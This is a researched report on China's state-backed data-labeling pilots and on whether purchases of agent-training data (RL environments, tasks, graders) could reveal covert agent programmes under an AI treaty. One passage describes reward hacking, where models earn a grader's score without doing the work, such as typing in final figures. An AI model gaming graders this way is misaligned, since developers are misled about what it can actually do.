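# China's state-promoted data-labeling industry and what outsiders can see of it

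## What is agent-training data, and why would anyone watch who buys it?

Data labeling is the work of filtering, cleaning, tagging and checking data so that developers can train AI models on it. "Data annotation" is another translation of the same Chinese term. Since 2023 the Chinese government has promoted labeling as an industry through subsidies, technical standards, job training and a set of pilot cities. The effort is led by the National Data Administration (NDA), which sits under China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. A labeling base is a city the NDA has chosen for the pilot, or a site within one.

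Over roughly the same years, the training material that leading AI companies most want has changed, because they are now building agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software or other tools, with little human direction. Tagged pictures do little to teach a model how to file an expense report or repair a program. The model needs to practise such tasks in an environment that somebody has to build. Whether Chinese developers get this material from the state's labelling programme, foreign sellers or their own engineers bears on how far China has got with agents. Outside analysts, meaning people and bodies outside China with no inspection rights, have to work this out from public, commercial or leaked information.

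### From boxes on photographs to simulated offices

A typical labeling job in the 2010s was to draw a box around every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a photograph of a street. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's account of the industry, attributes most of the early revenue of Scale AI, an American labeling company, to a handful of firms working on self-driving cars, including Apple, Uber, Tesla and Google's Waymo.

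Chatbots needed a different kind of data. Brendan Foody, who runs the American company Mercor, describes the change in a mid-2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. From about 2020, crowds of workers wrote sample answers for a model to imitate, or marked which of its answers they preferred, and developers used those preferences to train it. By 2024 buyers were moving from crowds to lawyers, doctors, bankers and software engineers, because a worker who knows less than the model cannot reliably mark its mistakes. Foody has an interest in this account because Mercor sells experts' work. It is a data vendor, meaning a company that sells labeled data, expert work or training environments to AI developers.

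The newest product is the reinforcement-learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace, such as a cloned website or a code repository, where a model attempts tasks and is trained on the scores it receives. A test, rubric or program called a grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. Agent-training data consists of environments, tasks, graders and recorded attempts.

Developers pay for this material because they cannot scrape it. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that developers had the whole internet for the first stage of training, but no comparable stock of gradable tasks exists, and people must construct most of these tasks from scratch. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies in the business.

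### One task, from the prompt to the changed model

The fullest public description of the trade is by Barber and Denain, who wrote it for the research organisation Epoch AI. Early in 2026, they gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. One of their examples is a copy of Excel.

The environment is a working imitation of the spreadsheet program, with a file of raw sales data and a fixed set of actions the model can take, such as clicking a cell or typing into it. The task is a written instruction to make a pivot table that shows revenue by region. The grader compares the model's result with a correct table.

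The model then attempts the task many times. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average score is 0.25. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, which gives the two successful attempts +0.75 and the six failed ones −0.25. (It also rescales these numbers without changing their signs.) The update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

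If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so buyers care how hard a task is. Several people Barber and Denain consulted wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These two rules roughly agree, since a model with a 2 percent chance on each attempt has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) and about a 92 percent chance in 128. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it around 70 percent of the time. A cloned spreadsheet can therefore be used for years and support hundreds of tasks, but the developer needs harder tasks as the model improves.

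Graders are the difficult part because models find ways to earn the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a grader that checked only the final figures would pass a model that had typed them in by hand. The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

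Some tasks take much longer than making a pivot table. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody described one for which lawyers from leading firms wrote up a scenario from a real project and outlined the emails, messages and files that would surround it. Mercor loaded these into a copy of Google's office software. The model had to search them and work out an oil-tanker company's maximum liability under a particular statute, and its answer was scored with a rubric the lawyers had written. Foody said some of Mercor's tasks take a person up to a month.

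### What it costs

These are prices that people in and around the American market have quoted.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Who reports it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
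| One task | $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as an example for law | Foody, for Sequoia Capital, mid-2026 |
| One contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |

The totals vary even more than the unit prices. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, which at $20,000 each comes to several million dollars. Foody said that a leading developer might take 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor alone. At $2,000 each, that would be $100 million a month, though he did not say that orders that large are sold at that price. Barber and Denain repeat a press report of September 2025 that Anthropic, an American developer, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projection of about $19 billion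 for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, so agent-training data is expensive but still a modest part of a large developer's budget.

### Purchases as a warning sign

Suppose governments or companies agreed to build only tools, which help a person who stays in charge, or narrow systems for one job, such as reading X-rays. A developer that kept the agreement would have little use for thousands of long tasks that run across email, a browser and a code editor. Buying them might therefore reveal a covert programme to build agents, perhaps before any agent existed.

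Several features of agent-training data make it plausible to watch who buys it. Its content can suggest what it is for, whereas a chip looks the same whatever model it trains. Producing it also takes a great deal of human labour, and workers remember what they did and talk about it. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to Foody. Sales are also concentrated among a few companies. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market.

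Yet the literature on verifying AI agreements is mainly about computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the bargain imagined here. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence but allow application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the standard measure of computing work) and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Inspectors would track chips, check how they are used, and monitor compliance with the limits on research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

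Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They want to oversee the chips and the staff to establish which data a developer trained on. The six layers do not include sales records, and the paper treats open-source information only as a less robust supplement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the computing spent on pre-training as its proxy for danger, and pre-training comes before a model does any of the practice described above. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorised training runs and data centres.

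Other proposals come closer to this idea, but each leaves part of it out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the American government require cloud companies to check who rents large amounts of AI computing, much as banks check their clients. Academic work on the governance of training data has suggested the same duty for data vendors, along with mandatory reporting of datasets. Dagher goes further and would bar American vendors from selling to listed Chinese developers. For every other sale, the vendor would have to establish who really owns the customer and what the data will train. His aim is to keep the data out of China, and he does not discuss covert agents. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using anti-money-laundering methods to find hidden training runs by combining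 company records, tenders, imports, job advertisements and electricity use. It does not include purchases of training data, and the author calls the idea "very raw".

The warning-sign idea is thinly sourced. It is inferred from related proposals, and nobody seems to have tested a detailed version of it.

Watching who buys this data could still add something to a regime based on monitoring chips. Mercor trained the Chinese model GLM-4.7 further on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 of computing, and Foody reports that its score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, which is about 2,800 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, $500,000 buys 250,000 chip-hours, or roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is just inside the range that their treaty would monitor but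 allow. Inspectors could not object to such a run on size alone, so they would need to know what tasks the model had been trained on.

Watching purchases has serious weaknesses, however. A developer can make the material itself, and one founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" of late. They list secrecy among the reasons, and a company evading a treaty would have more cause than most for it. Developers hardly need a vendor for coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and kept 21,336 usable tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one model on 24,667 tasks drawn from the same kind of source. A sale also doesn't show how the buyer uses the material. Asked whether customers train on an environment directly or only collect successful attempts from it as examples,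 one founder replied that this "would be pretty hard to answer". A large purchase could give investigators a lead, but they could infer almost nothing from an absence of purchases.

A buyer can also use the same cloned office to test a finished model, or to train an ordinary assistant to use a spreadsheet for a person who checks each step. An employee of one vendor estimated that requests for training outnumber those for testing by 10 to 20 times, so an innocent use is less likely but still plausible.

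### What an outsider would have to learn

For a purchase to serve as a warning, an outside analyst would have to learn that it happened, who the buyer was, what the buyer received, and how much.

Outsiders can easily miss these sales. Most environment companies are young, have fewer than 20 employees and serve one to three customers, according to Kourabi and Patel, and most keep their products private under exclusive contracts. Dagher thinks the small number of customers helps enforcement, and it would help a regulator who can demand a vendor's books. An analyst without that power has to detect a transaction that only a few people know about.

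Identifying the buyer is a separate problem because the name on a contract may belong to an intermediary, so Dagher's rule would make vendors look for the real owner. Much of the public information about buyers is informed belief, such as Kourabi and Patel's view that Surge, an American vendor, sells to Chinese developers.

An invoice for "data services" could be for boxes drawn around objects in street photographs or for a month-long legal task in a simulated office, and only the second is relevant to training agents. An analyst would want to know which software the environment imitates, how long the tasks are and what kind of grader scores them.

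It is hard to infer the number of tasks from a contract's value. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a $1 million contract buys 500 to 5,000 tasks; at the extremes that Foody quotes, it buys 100 to 20,000. With exclusive rights, it would buy a quarter or a fifth as many.

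## How has the Chinese government promoted data labeling since 2023?

Data labeling became state policy in China as part of a wider effort to get organisations to share, trade and use their data. The government listed data as a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In October 2023 it set up the National Data Administration (NDA) to run this policy, according to *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The NDA's work ranges from setting the basic rules on data to planning the digital economy, so labeling is a small part of it. *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), a study of the labeling industry by the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes labeling as a small opening that serves a much larger national strategy.

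The NDA works largely by picking examples for others to copy. Under a three-year action plan for data, it has published 417 model cases and identified 760 ways of using data across 11 industries. It has promoted labeling the same way, starting with a handful of cities.

### Seven cities

In May 2024 the NDA chose seven cities to build labeling bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. *Seven Chinese cities selected to pilot AI data annotation development* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, cites the NDA's official WeChat account for the list. The cities range from Shenyang in the north-east to Haikou on the southern island of Hainan, and include both provincial capitals and smaller cities such as Datong.

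In this first round, each city took on labeling as a whole and did not specialise in one industry, according to 吴 (2026), in *再获数据标注国家级试点，长沙工程机械产业智能化按下“加速键”*, an article for a Hunan news site. By July 2026 the seven cities had labeled more than 119 petabytes of data and employed about 140,000 people to do this work, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026).

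### The Opinions of December 2024

The main policy document came seven months after the choice of cities. The NDRC, the NDA, the Ministry of Finance, and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issued it on 26 December 2024, and the NDRC put it on its website on 13 January 2025. The English translation is the NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) (the Opinions). In Chinese administration, "opinions" are guidance from higher offices to lower ones. These went to the planning, data, finance and labour departments of every province and the larger cities.

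The only numerical target in the Opinions is for the industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year on average up to 2027. Three years of growth at exactly 20 percent would make it about 73 percent larger. However, the four bodies give no starting size or base year, and they count filtering and cleaning as labeling. CAICT contrasts this broad definition with a narrow one, in which people mark up raw data to put their knowledge into a form a machine can read. Under the broad definition, growth in data cleaning counts toward the target, so the industry could reach it without doing any more skilled work.

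Much of the document is about creating demand for labeling. The four bodies want to make labeling a category of government procurement, so that departments can buy it as a separate service. They ask for a directory of public data to label, and they encourage departments to work with companies on labeling data and training AI models for government work. They also expect state-owned enterprises to generate orders, under a campaign to make better use of the enterprises' data. The four bodies single out industries including transport, medicine, finance, manufacturing and agriculture.

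On the supply side, the government wants a small number of strong companies. It encourages leading labeling firms to grow through mergers, acquisitions and restructuring, and hopes to raise "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. The heading of this clause in the English translation refers to "state-owned" entities, but the Chinese term printed beside it, 经营主体, means any business, and the clause is about labeling enterprises in general.

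The financial help mostly uses existing channels. Labeling companies are to benefit from larger tax deductions for research spending and from the tax breaks for high-tech enterprises. Local governments may issue vouchers that reduce what a company pays for data, algorithms or computing. The four bodies also encourage industrial funds and professional investors to invest more in the industry. They do not set an amount for any of these measures.

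The Opinions promise workers national occupational standards and skill certificates. Trade bodies, colleges and training organisations would assess them, and the resulting qualifications would count alongside existing professional ones. The labour ministry's signature makes sense because labeling creates jobs as well as data.

Another clause encourages Chinese companies to take on labeling work from abroad, using the country's digital infrastructure as a selling point. The four bodies also want Chinese companies and institutions to take the lead in writing international labeling standards. The Opinions cover selling labeling services abroad but not buying training data from American vendors, which is the trade that Dagher wants to stop.

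The remaining clauses cover laboratories, open-source tools, contests, security rules and a public service platform that the government would also use to monitor the industry.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the English translation and concluded in a short assessment that Beijing envisions a high-tech industry with highly educated workers instead of large numbers of badly paid annotators. The text largely supports this reading. The four bodies want key laboratories, technology innovation centres and "high-end professionals", and they want the country's main research programmes to include labeling.

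CSET's staff also wrote that the policy does not mention specific techniques to prioritise or invest in, and this is too strong. The clause on technology lists several, to be supported through the National Key Research and Development Program and other national science projects:

- semantic alignment across different kinds of data, for example matching a sentence to the part of a video that it describes;
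- "4D" labeling, which in practice usually means marking objects in three-dimensional scenes as they move over time;
- labeling for, or with the help of, large models;
- software for labeling several kinds of data, reviewing labels and assessing their quality;
- expert labeling based on chains of thought.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Experts label one by checking the steps or writing better ones, which takes more knowledge than drawing boxes around cars. This work is part of the same shift from crowds to professionals that Foody described in America. CSET's point still holds, though less strongly, because the four bodies do not rank these techniques or set a budget for any of them.

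### The 2026 plan and 32 more cities

By 2026 the National Data Administration (NDA) had shifted its focus from the labeling industry to the datasets that labeling produces. On 15 April it published a draft of the *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) and allowed one week for comments. The government released the final version on 8 June. The provisions described here come from the April draft, and the final wording may differ.

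The draft covers about twenty fields, from healthcare and energy to drones and robots. It calls for a "number of" validated datasets, model uses, skilled firms and standards by 2028 but sets no quantities. One of its six initiatives is about labeling, which the NDA wants to shift from mainly manual work to combinations of people and models. A model might label data for a person to correct, a person might label data for a model to check, or models might do both. For work that needs professional knowledge, the NDA proposes to certify and register experts in each industry to help produce data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

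The NDA also announced that it would add new pilot zones in phases, and warned regions to "avoid blindly following the latest trend" and not to duplicate one another's low-end facilities. Officials probably included the warning because they thought cities were likely to do this. A labeling centre is easy to open, since it needs little more than computers and people, and a national designation gives local officials an achievement to report.

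At a big-data trade fair in Guiyang at the end of August 2026, the NDA announced data-labeling pilots in 32 more cities and said that 14 state-owned companies would open up more than 6 billion data records. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports a total of 39 pilot cities, covering manufacturing, healthcare, transport and embodied AI (AI that controls physical machines such as robots).

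The figure of 39 probably includes Changsha twice. The city was in the first group, and 吴 reports that it is also in the second, this time for construction machinery. If so, the programme covers at most 38 different cities.

The new cities have narrower assignments than the original seven, and local reports show what these look like:

- Changsha has large makers of construction machinery, whose records of operation, repairs and building sites lie scattered across separate companies. An adviser at a Peking University institute in the city told 吴 that labeling them could lead to better maintenance forecasts and perhaps to smarter machines.
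- Wenzhou is the only city with the task of labeling data for clinical diagnosis and treatment, according to 王 (2026), in *温州成功入选国家数据标注先行先试城市 为临床诊治方向唯一试点*. Ten institutions support the pilot, among them a medical university and two of its hospitals. The eye hospital recently did a deal with a drug company over a labeled dataset, worth as much as 1.2 million yuan.
- Xiamen will label transport data. 翁 and 林 (2026), in *厦门以“智慧交通领域创新”方向入选第二批数据标注先行先试城市名单*, describe a city with a large port, an airport and three of the world's 500 biggest companies, all of them in supply chains. The city wants business problems to determine what people label.
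- Fuzhou will start with data from a network of drones, according to 福州日报's *福州入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市* (2026).

These assignments address the NDA's warning about duplication, since one city labels eye scans and another labels excavator faults. The natural customers are hospitals, ports and manufacturers, whose daily operations supply the material. None of the four cities is assigned programming or office software, where AI agents would practise. Wenzhou comes closest in one respect, because it can draw on doctors, the kind of specialist Mercor pays to write tasks and rubrics, but it is unclear whether they do similar work.

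The NDA has continued to add pilots for data policy in general. In November 2026 it opened a second round of "trusted data spaces", controlled systems where organisations can use one another's data while keeping track of it. According to 央视网's *国家数据局：开展新一批可信数据空间创新发展试点* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website, the new round should supply more data for training AI. Participants will also test charging by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model processes.

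### How central policy becomes local money

In the Opinions, the four bodies encourage "localities with the necessary conditions" to step up their support but set no fixed grant for cities, which in practice leaves the decision to places that can afford it. Regions and departments can make their own arrangements to pay for data and labeling, and local governments issue the vouchers that the four bodies recommend.

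A computing voucher works as a discount. With a hypothetical voucher covering 30 percent of the bill, a labeling firm that rented 1 million yuan of computing would pay 700,000 yuan and the city would pay the other 300,000. The firm has to spend its own money to get the discount, and the city decides which firms qualify.

In its 2026 draft, the National Data Administration went a little further, encouraging local governments to set up special funds and asking them to plan their procurement budgets for data. It also wanted rules to protect officials from blame if they follow procedure and a project fails. This protection matters because officials take a risk when they approve spending on data whose value nobody can yet measure.

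A local government then invites applications. Wuhan's 2026 application form, *武汉市2026年高质量数据集建设任务专项申报材料*, is for projects to build datasets, a category that includes labeling and other work. A company chooses one of 12 fields, such as car manufacturing, life sciences or intelligent robots. It reports the previous year's revenue and research spending, with proof, along with the project's total investment, its funding sources and whether work has begun. Another organisation recommends the project, and the company signs a promise to complete it.

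The investment figure on the form is the applicant's own, and the size of any award depends on the city. This makes the programme's cost hard to establish from outside. The central documents give no total, so an analyst would have to collect the rules and award notices of dozens of cities, some of which also support data projects under other headings.

Shanghai's data bureau, 上海市数据局, runs its own competition for dataset pilots. Applicants must be registered in the city, and those backed by an industry regulator or a district data bureau have priority. An expert panel chooses among them. The bureau excludes projects that the NDA already selected for its national dataset pilot in 2025, which spreads the support and reduces double counting.

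Some of the support is official recognition. In the Opinions, the four bodies asked for a selection of outstanding labeling cases, and in April 2025 Guangdong province was collecting candidates on a standard form, the *广东省数据标注案例申报书* (2025). This recognition may help a company attract customers or investors, though the province need not pay it anything.

### Do the policies mention agents?

The Opinions do not mention agents, reinforcement learning or RL environments. The closest item is chain-of-thought labeling, which suits models that reason through a problem in text, but a model learning to operate a spreadsheet also needs a spreadsheet to work in. The omission is weak evidence about the intentions of the NDRC and its partners, because they wrote the document at the end of 2024, when the market for RL environments was still young, and its general call for expert labeling could cover such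 work later.

The 2026 policies explicitly mention AI agents. A government action plan released that January set a goal of 1,000 high-level industrial AI agents and 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027, according to Global Times' *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation* (2026). In the April draft, the National Data Administration describes AI as moving from dialogue towards "decision-making and execution" and plans demonstration projects that pair datasets with agents. The draft also lists reinforcement learning among the training stages that datasets should serve.

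The NDA wants two kinds of resources built for agents. The first is knowledge bases, knowledge graphs and ontologies, which are organised stores of facts about a field. An agent can consult them while it works but cannot practise on them. The second is datasets for planning complex tasks, long-range reasoning, interacting with people, and making and carrying out decisions. Recorded attempts at a task would fit this description well, and the tasks themselves might too.

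The draft does not mention RL environments. It encourages simulation, but mainly to produce data for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, or where real data is scarce or expensive. It also calls for evaluation datasets, which, like graders, measure performance, although the NDA intends them to show whether a dataset or model is good enough for an industry. A Chinese company could build a simulated office and fairly describe it as part of this plan, but the draft does not require labeling bases to build one.

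Local plans now use the same terms. On 2 December 2026, Beijing's city government published a plan to build 200 datasets for advanced industries by 2028, which would serve 100 industry models and agent applications. *北京力爭 建200個高精尖數據集*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, lists fields including high-end equipment, new-energy vehicles, medicine and aerospace. The datasets may contain data for training agents, or they may contain sensor readings and technical manuals that an agent looks up.

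The official paperwork would not show the difference between the two either. On Guangdong's form, a company states the size of its labeling project in terabytes and ticks a box for the kind of data: structured data, text, video, audio, images or "other". An imitation of Slack would probably go under "other" and would take up less space than a few days of footage from a street camera.

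## What do the state-backed labeling bases produce?

The central government measures the output of its labeling bases by file size, as Guangdong's form does for projects. At a meeting in Chengdu in March 2025, officials put the combined output of the seven original cities at 17,282 terabytes. By mid-2026 it had passed 119 petabytes (PB), or 119,000 terabytes. File size is a poor guide to how much work people did or what kind of AI the data will train.

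### Two official counts

CAICT gives figures for the seven cities up to the middle of 2025. *我国已建成高质量数据集总量超500PB* (王, 2025), a short report in the People's Daily, gives the staff numbers for that September. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) gives the total that officials announced at a national conference in December. Xinhua reported the latest figures in July 2026.

| Date | Labeled data | Workers | Labeling firms | AI models served | Reported by |
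|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 17.3 PB | 58,000 | 223 | – | CAICT |
| Mid-2025 | Over 29 PB | – | – | 163 | CAICT |
| End of September 2025 | – | 85,000 | 362 | – | 王 |
| End of 2025 | Over 85 PB | – | – | 260 | 高 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 119 PB | About 140,000 | – | – | Xinhua |

The rows may not all measure the same thing. CAICT describes the 17.3 PB as the total scale of labeling, but the 29 PB as the size of 524 datasets that the cities had built. Neither CAICT nor Xinhua explains whether a video counts again when a second team labels it, or whether the original recording counts along with the labels. "Models served" is also vague. The officials did not name any of the 260 models, and a model could be a leading developer's chatbot or a program that spots cracks in a factory's castings.

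The NDA also counts "high-quality datasets" nationwide, whoever built them. The total was more than 500 PB in September 2025, and more than 100,000 datasets and 890 PB at the end of the year. GMT8 Press' *Jiangsu* (2026) gives 116,000 datasets and 960 PB for the end of March. Xinhua's figures for the end of June are about 120,000 datasets and 1,565 PB, and GDN Online (2026) reports more than 126,000 datasets and 1,815 PB for August.

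There are at least written standards for the national count. Under the NDA's guidance, a technical committee drafted documents on how to build, format, classify and evaluate high-quality datasets. The published totals do not show how many datasets have passed an evaluation.

The seven cities' 119 PB equals about 8 percent of the national volume in mid-2026, but it cannot be treated as a share of that volume because officials have not explained how far, if at all, the two counts overlap.

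The national figures also grew unevenly. From the end of March to the end of June 2026, the number of datasets rose by about 4,000, or 3 percent, while their volume rose by 605 PB, or 63 percent, after growing by only 70 PB in the previous quarter. If all the extra volume came from new datasets, they averaged about 150 terabytes each, compared with 8 for the older ones. A few huge video collections would explain this, as would additions to existing datasets or a change in what officials count. This pattern looks more like institutions reporting their holdings in batches than like steady production.

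### The work at the sites

American and European firms often send labeling to poorer countries. Chinese companies are more likely to label Chinese-language data themselves or send it to smaller inland cities, according to *Global data empires* (Wu et al., 2025). Friday Harbor's *East Data, West Computing, and Descending Labor* (2026), an essay from a mapping laboratory at the University of Washington, describes workers outlining cars and tumours, transcribing speech, ranking a chatbot's answers, reviewing politically risky posts and monitoring automated customer service.

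Datong, a coal city in Shanxi province, is one of the original seven. In June 2025 ONTIME DATA opened a centre there under an agreement with the city's data bureau. The company belongs to ONTIME, a ride-hailing business that runs robotaxis and is backed by the carmaker GAC. Gasgoo's *GAC-backed ONTIME DATA inaugurates data annotation base in Datong city* (2025), which reads much like a company announcement, reports plans for more than 500 labelers there, with over 200 to start.

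Across all its sites, ONTIME DATA had more than 1,500 labelers producing over 700,000 labeled frames a month (a frame is usually one still image or one sweep of a sensor). That is about 470 frames per labeler per month, or a little over 20 per working day, so each frame would take more than 20 minutes if most of the labelers did this work.

The company's clients include makers of self-driving cars, such as Pony.ai, and three developers of large AI models: Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba Cloud. It has also expanded into law, finance, healthcare and data for large models. Gasgoo does not report what each client buys, so ByteDance could be paying for street scenes, ranked chatbot answers or something else. The client list also covers the whole company, and Gasgoo does not report which orders go to Datong, so the list does not show whether workers there produce agent-training data.

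Guizhou, a mountainous province in the south-west, had no city among the first seven but has built a labeling industry. 赵 and 陈 (2026) reported in *万人入行,大山里的标注正“火热”*, on the People's Daily website, that the industry had more than 10,000 workers at 75 companies in December 2025. At one of them, a branch of the Shanghai firm 本原智数 in the provincial capital, Guiyang, a worker draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and stone bollards. He works in a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of a road made up of the points where a laser scanner's beam hit something. The branch opened in July 2025, had 300 staff within six months and planned to pass 1,000 in 2026.

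The Xiaolanshan base opened on the edge of Guiyang in November 2025, with 330 workstations. Companies there pay no office rent and receive help with wages. One labeler, a third-year animation design student, was recruited after a labeling firm gave a talk at her university. She pays 150 yuan (about $20) a month for a room and travels to work on a special bus. The first company at the base hopes for more than 100 million yuan in revenue in 2027, or roughly 300,000 yuan per workstation if all its staff work there.

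Tencent, which develops large models, employs labelers directly in Chengdu. A recruitment notice from its operations subsidiary (2026), which Sichuan University circulated to its students, offers internships with the department that collects, cleans, labels, buys and synthesises data for Tencent's large models. The interns label images, text, video and audio. Interns in one post sort and assess 3D objects, including some from the game engine Unreal, apparently for models that generate such objects. The subsidiary also has branches in Hefei and Haikou, two more of the seven base cities. The Chengdu work may have no connection with the city's base, and it's unclear whether official figures include it.

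The other cities' plans are mostly about local industry. Changsha set out in 2024 to label data from manufacturing, healthcare, teaching, tourism and mapping. Hefei wants to lead the world in labeling speech and different languages.

Official announcements about the bases give the total number of jobs but not the wages. An older article by the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reports pay of 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month in rural Qingjian, compared with about 10,000 in the eastern city of Hangzhou. The gap explains why labeling firms move inland. In Wuzhong, a small north-western city, Global Times found about 200 people labeling images, video and text in a former shopping mall.

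Training is usually short and practical. Vocational colleges provide many of the workers, and China has recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation since 2019, according to Friday Harbor. CAICT expects the workforce to shift towards graduates with specialist knowledge and notes that everyone on one of Baidu's labeling teams has a bachelor's degree. But Baidu is a leading developer, and its team may be very different from the workforce in Datong or Wuzhong.

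### What a petabyte measures

A laser scan of 100,000 points, at 16 bytes per point, takes up 1.6 megabytes. When the worker in Guiyang draws a box around a car in the scan, he adds only seven numbers: three for the box's position, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. The file hardly grows whether he draws one box or fifty. The petabyte figures therefore mostly measure the recordings that labelers receive, and only very loosely what they add.

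The 119 PB works out to about 0.85 terabytes for each of the 140,000 workers. This figure is rough because the data probably accumulated over several years, while the headcount is for one moment, but it's enough to rule out text as the main material. Someone reading 250 words a minute, at about six bytes a word, gets through roughly 180 megabytes in a working year, so reading 0.85 terabytes would take nearly 5,000 years. The same amount of compressed high-definition video, at 2.25 gigabytes an hour, would take about 380 hours to watch, or less than ten weeks of full-time work. Raw recordings from cameras and laser scanners take up even more space per hour.

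Volume per worker has nearly tripled from 0.3 terabytes in March 2025. Workers may be relying more on software to draw bounding boxes, or the material may have shifted further towards video. CAICT estimates that training a large model takes between a few terabytes and several hundred terabytes of raw data, so the cities' total is more than a hundred times what even a very large model needs.

Agent-training data takes up far less room. Foody thought a leading developer might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. If a base made tasks at that rate for a year, it would produce 600,000, worth $1.2 billion at $2,000 each. Even if each task, with its documents, grader and copy of the software, filled a gigabyte, which is generous for work that is mostly text, they would total 600 terabytes, or 0.5 percent of 119 PB. Officials publish the total in whole petabytes, so a programme of this size could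 leave the published figure unchanged.

Recording an hour of screen video of people or models at work for every task would add another 1.35 PB, which is still only about 1 percent of the total.

The number of workers isn't much more revealing. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. Adding that many people to the seven cities' labelers would increase the workforce by just over 3 percent, which is small next to its growth of about 65 percent between September 2025 and the middle of 2026. The number of lawyers or programmers at the bases would be far more useful, but the official totals do not separate them from people drawing boxes.

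### Signs of agent work

A large effort to produce agent-training data might not show up in the official figures, so evidence for one has to come from descriptions of the work. CAICT's study has the fullest list of what labelers in China do, covering text, images, speech, video, point clouds and the combined data that robots need. The text examples are tasks such as marking parts of speech, emotions and names, for use in customer service or medical records. The list doesn't include code tasks, simulated software or graders.

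CAICT does discuss reinforcement learning, but mainly as a process in which people compare or score a model's answers, which was standard for chatbots and needs no environment. CAICT also argues that DeepSeek's methods reduce the need for traditional labeling, since the company generates much of its data automatically. CAICT published the study in August 2025, when the American market for environments was growing quickly, so newer kinds of work may have come too late for the list.

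The language had changed a little by August 2026. At the trade fair in Guiyang, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, talked about "environment as data", according to *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (Yin and Liu, 2026). He meant that a model can learn from the feedback it receives while it experiments and corrects itself, which is very close to the idea behind RL environments. He was talking about science and industry in general, so although his remarks are evidence that a leading Chinese researcher wants such environments, they don't show that a labeling base makes them.

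The closest match to training data for software agents is movement data for robots. Local governments have set up dozens of centres to produce it, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which draws on reporting by Rest of World. At one centre, hundreds of young people spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. A Xinhua photograph from December 2025 shows a humanoid robot practising carrying boxes at a data-collection centre in Hefei. Robots and software agents both learn from recorded attempts at a task, but recordings of box-carrying don't teach a model to use a spreadsheet.

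The lack of any known example is some evidence that the bases don't produce simulated offices. Local officials eagerly publicise their bases, and Beijing wants labeling to look like a high-tech industry, so a city that produced them would have good reason to show them off. But a model developer may demand secrecy from its supplier, and a company could describe the work as "expert labeling" or "data for large models". ONTIME DATA's legal and financial work could include agent tasks under such a description.

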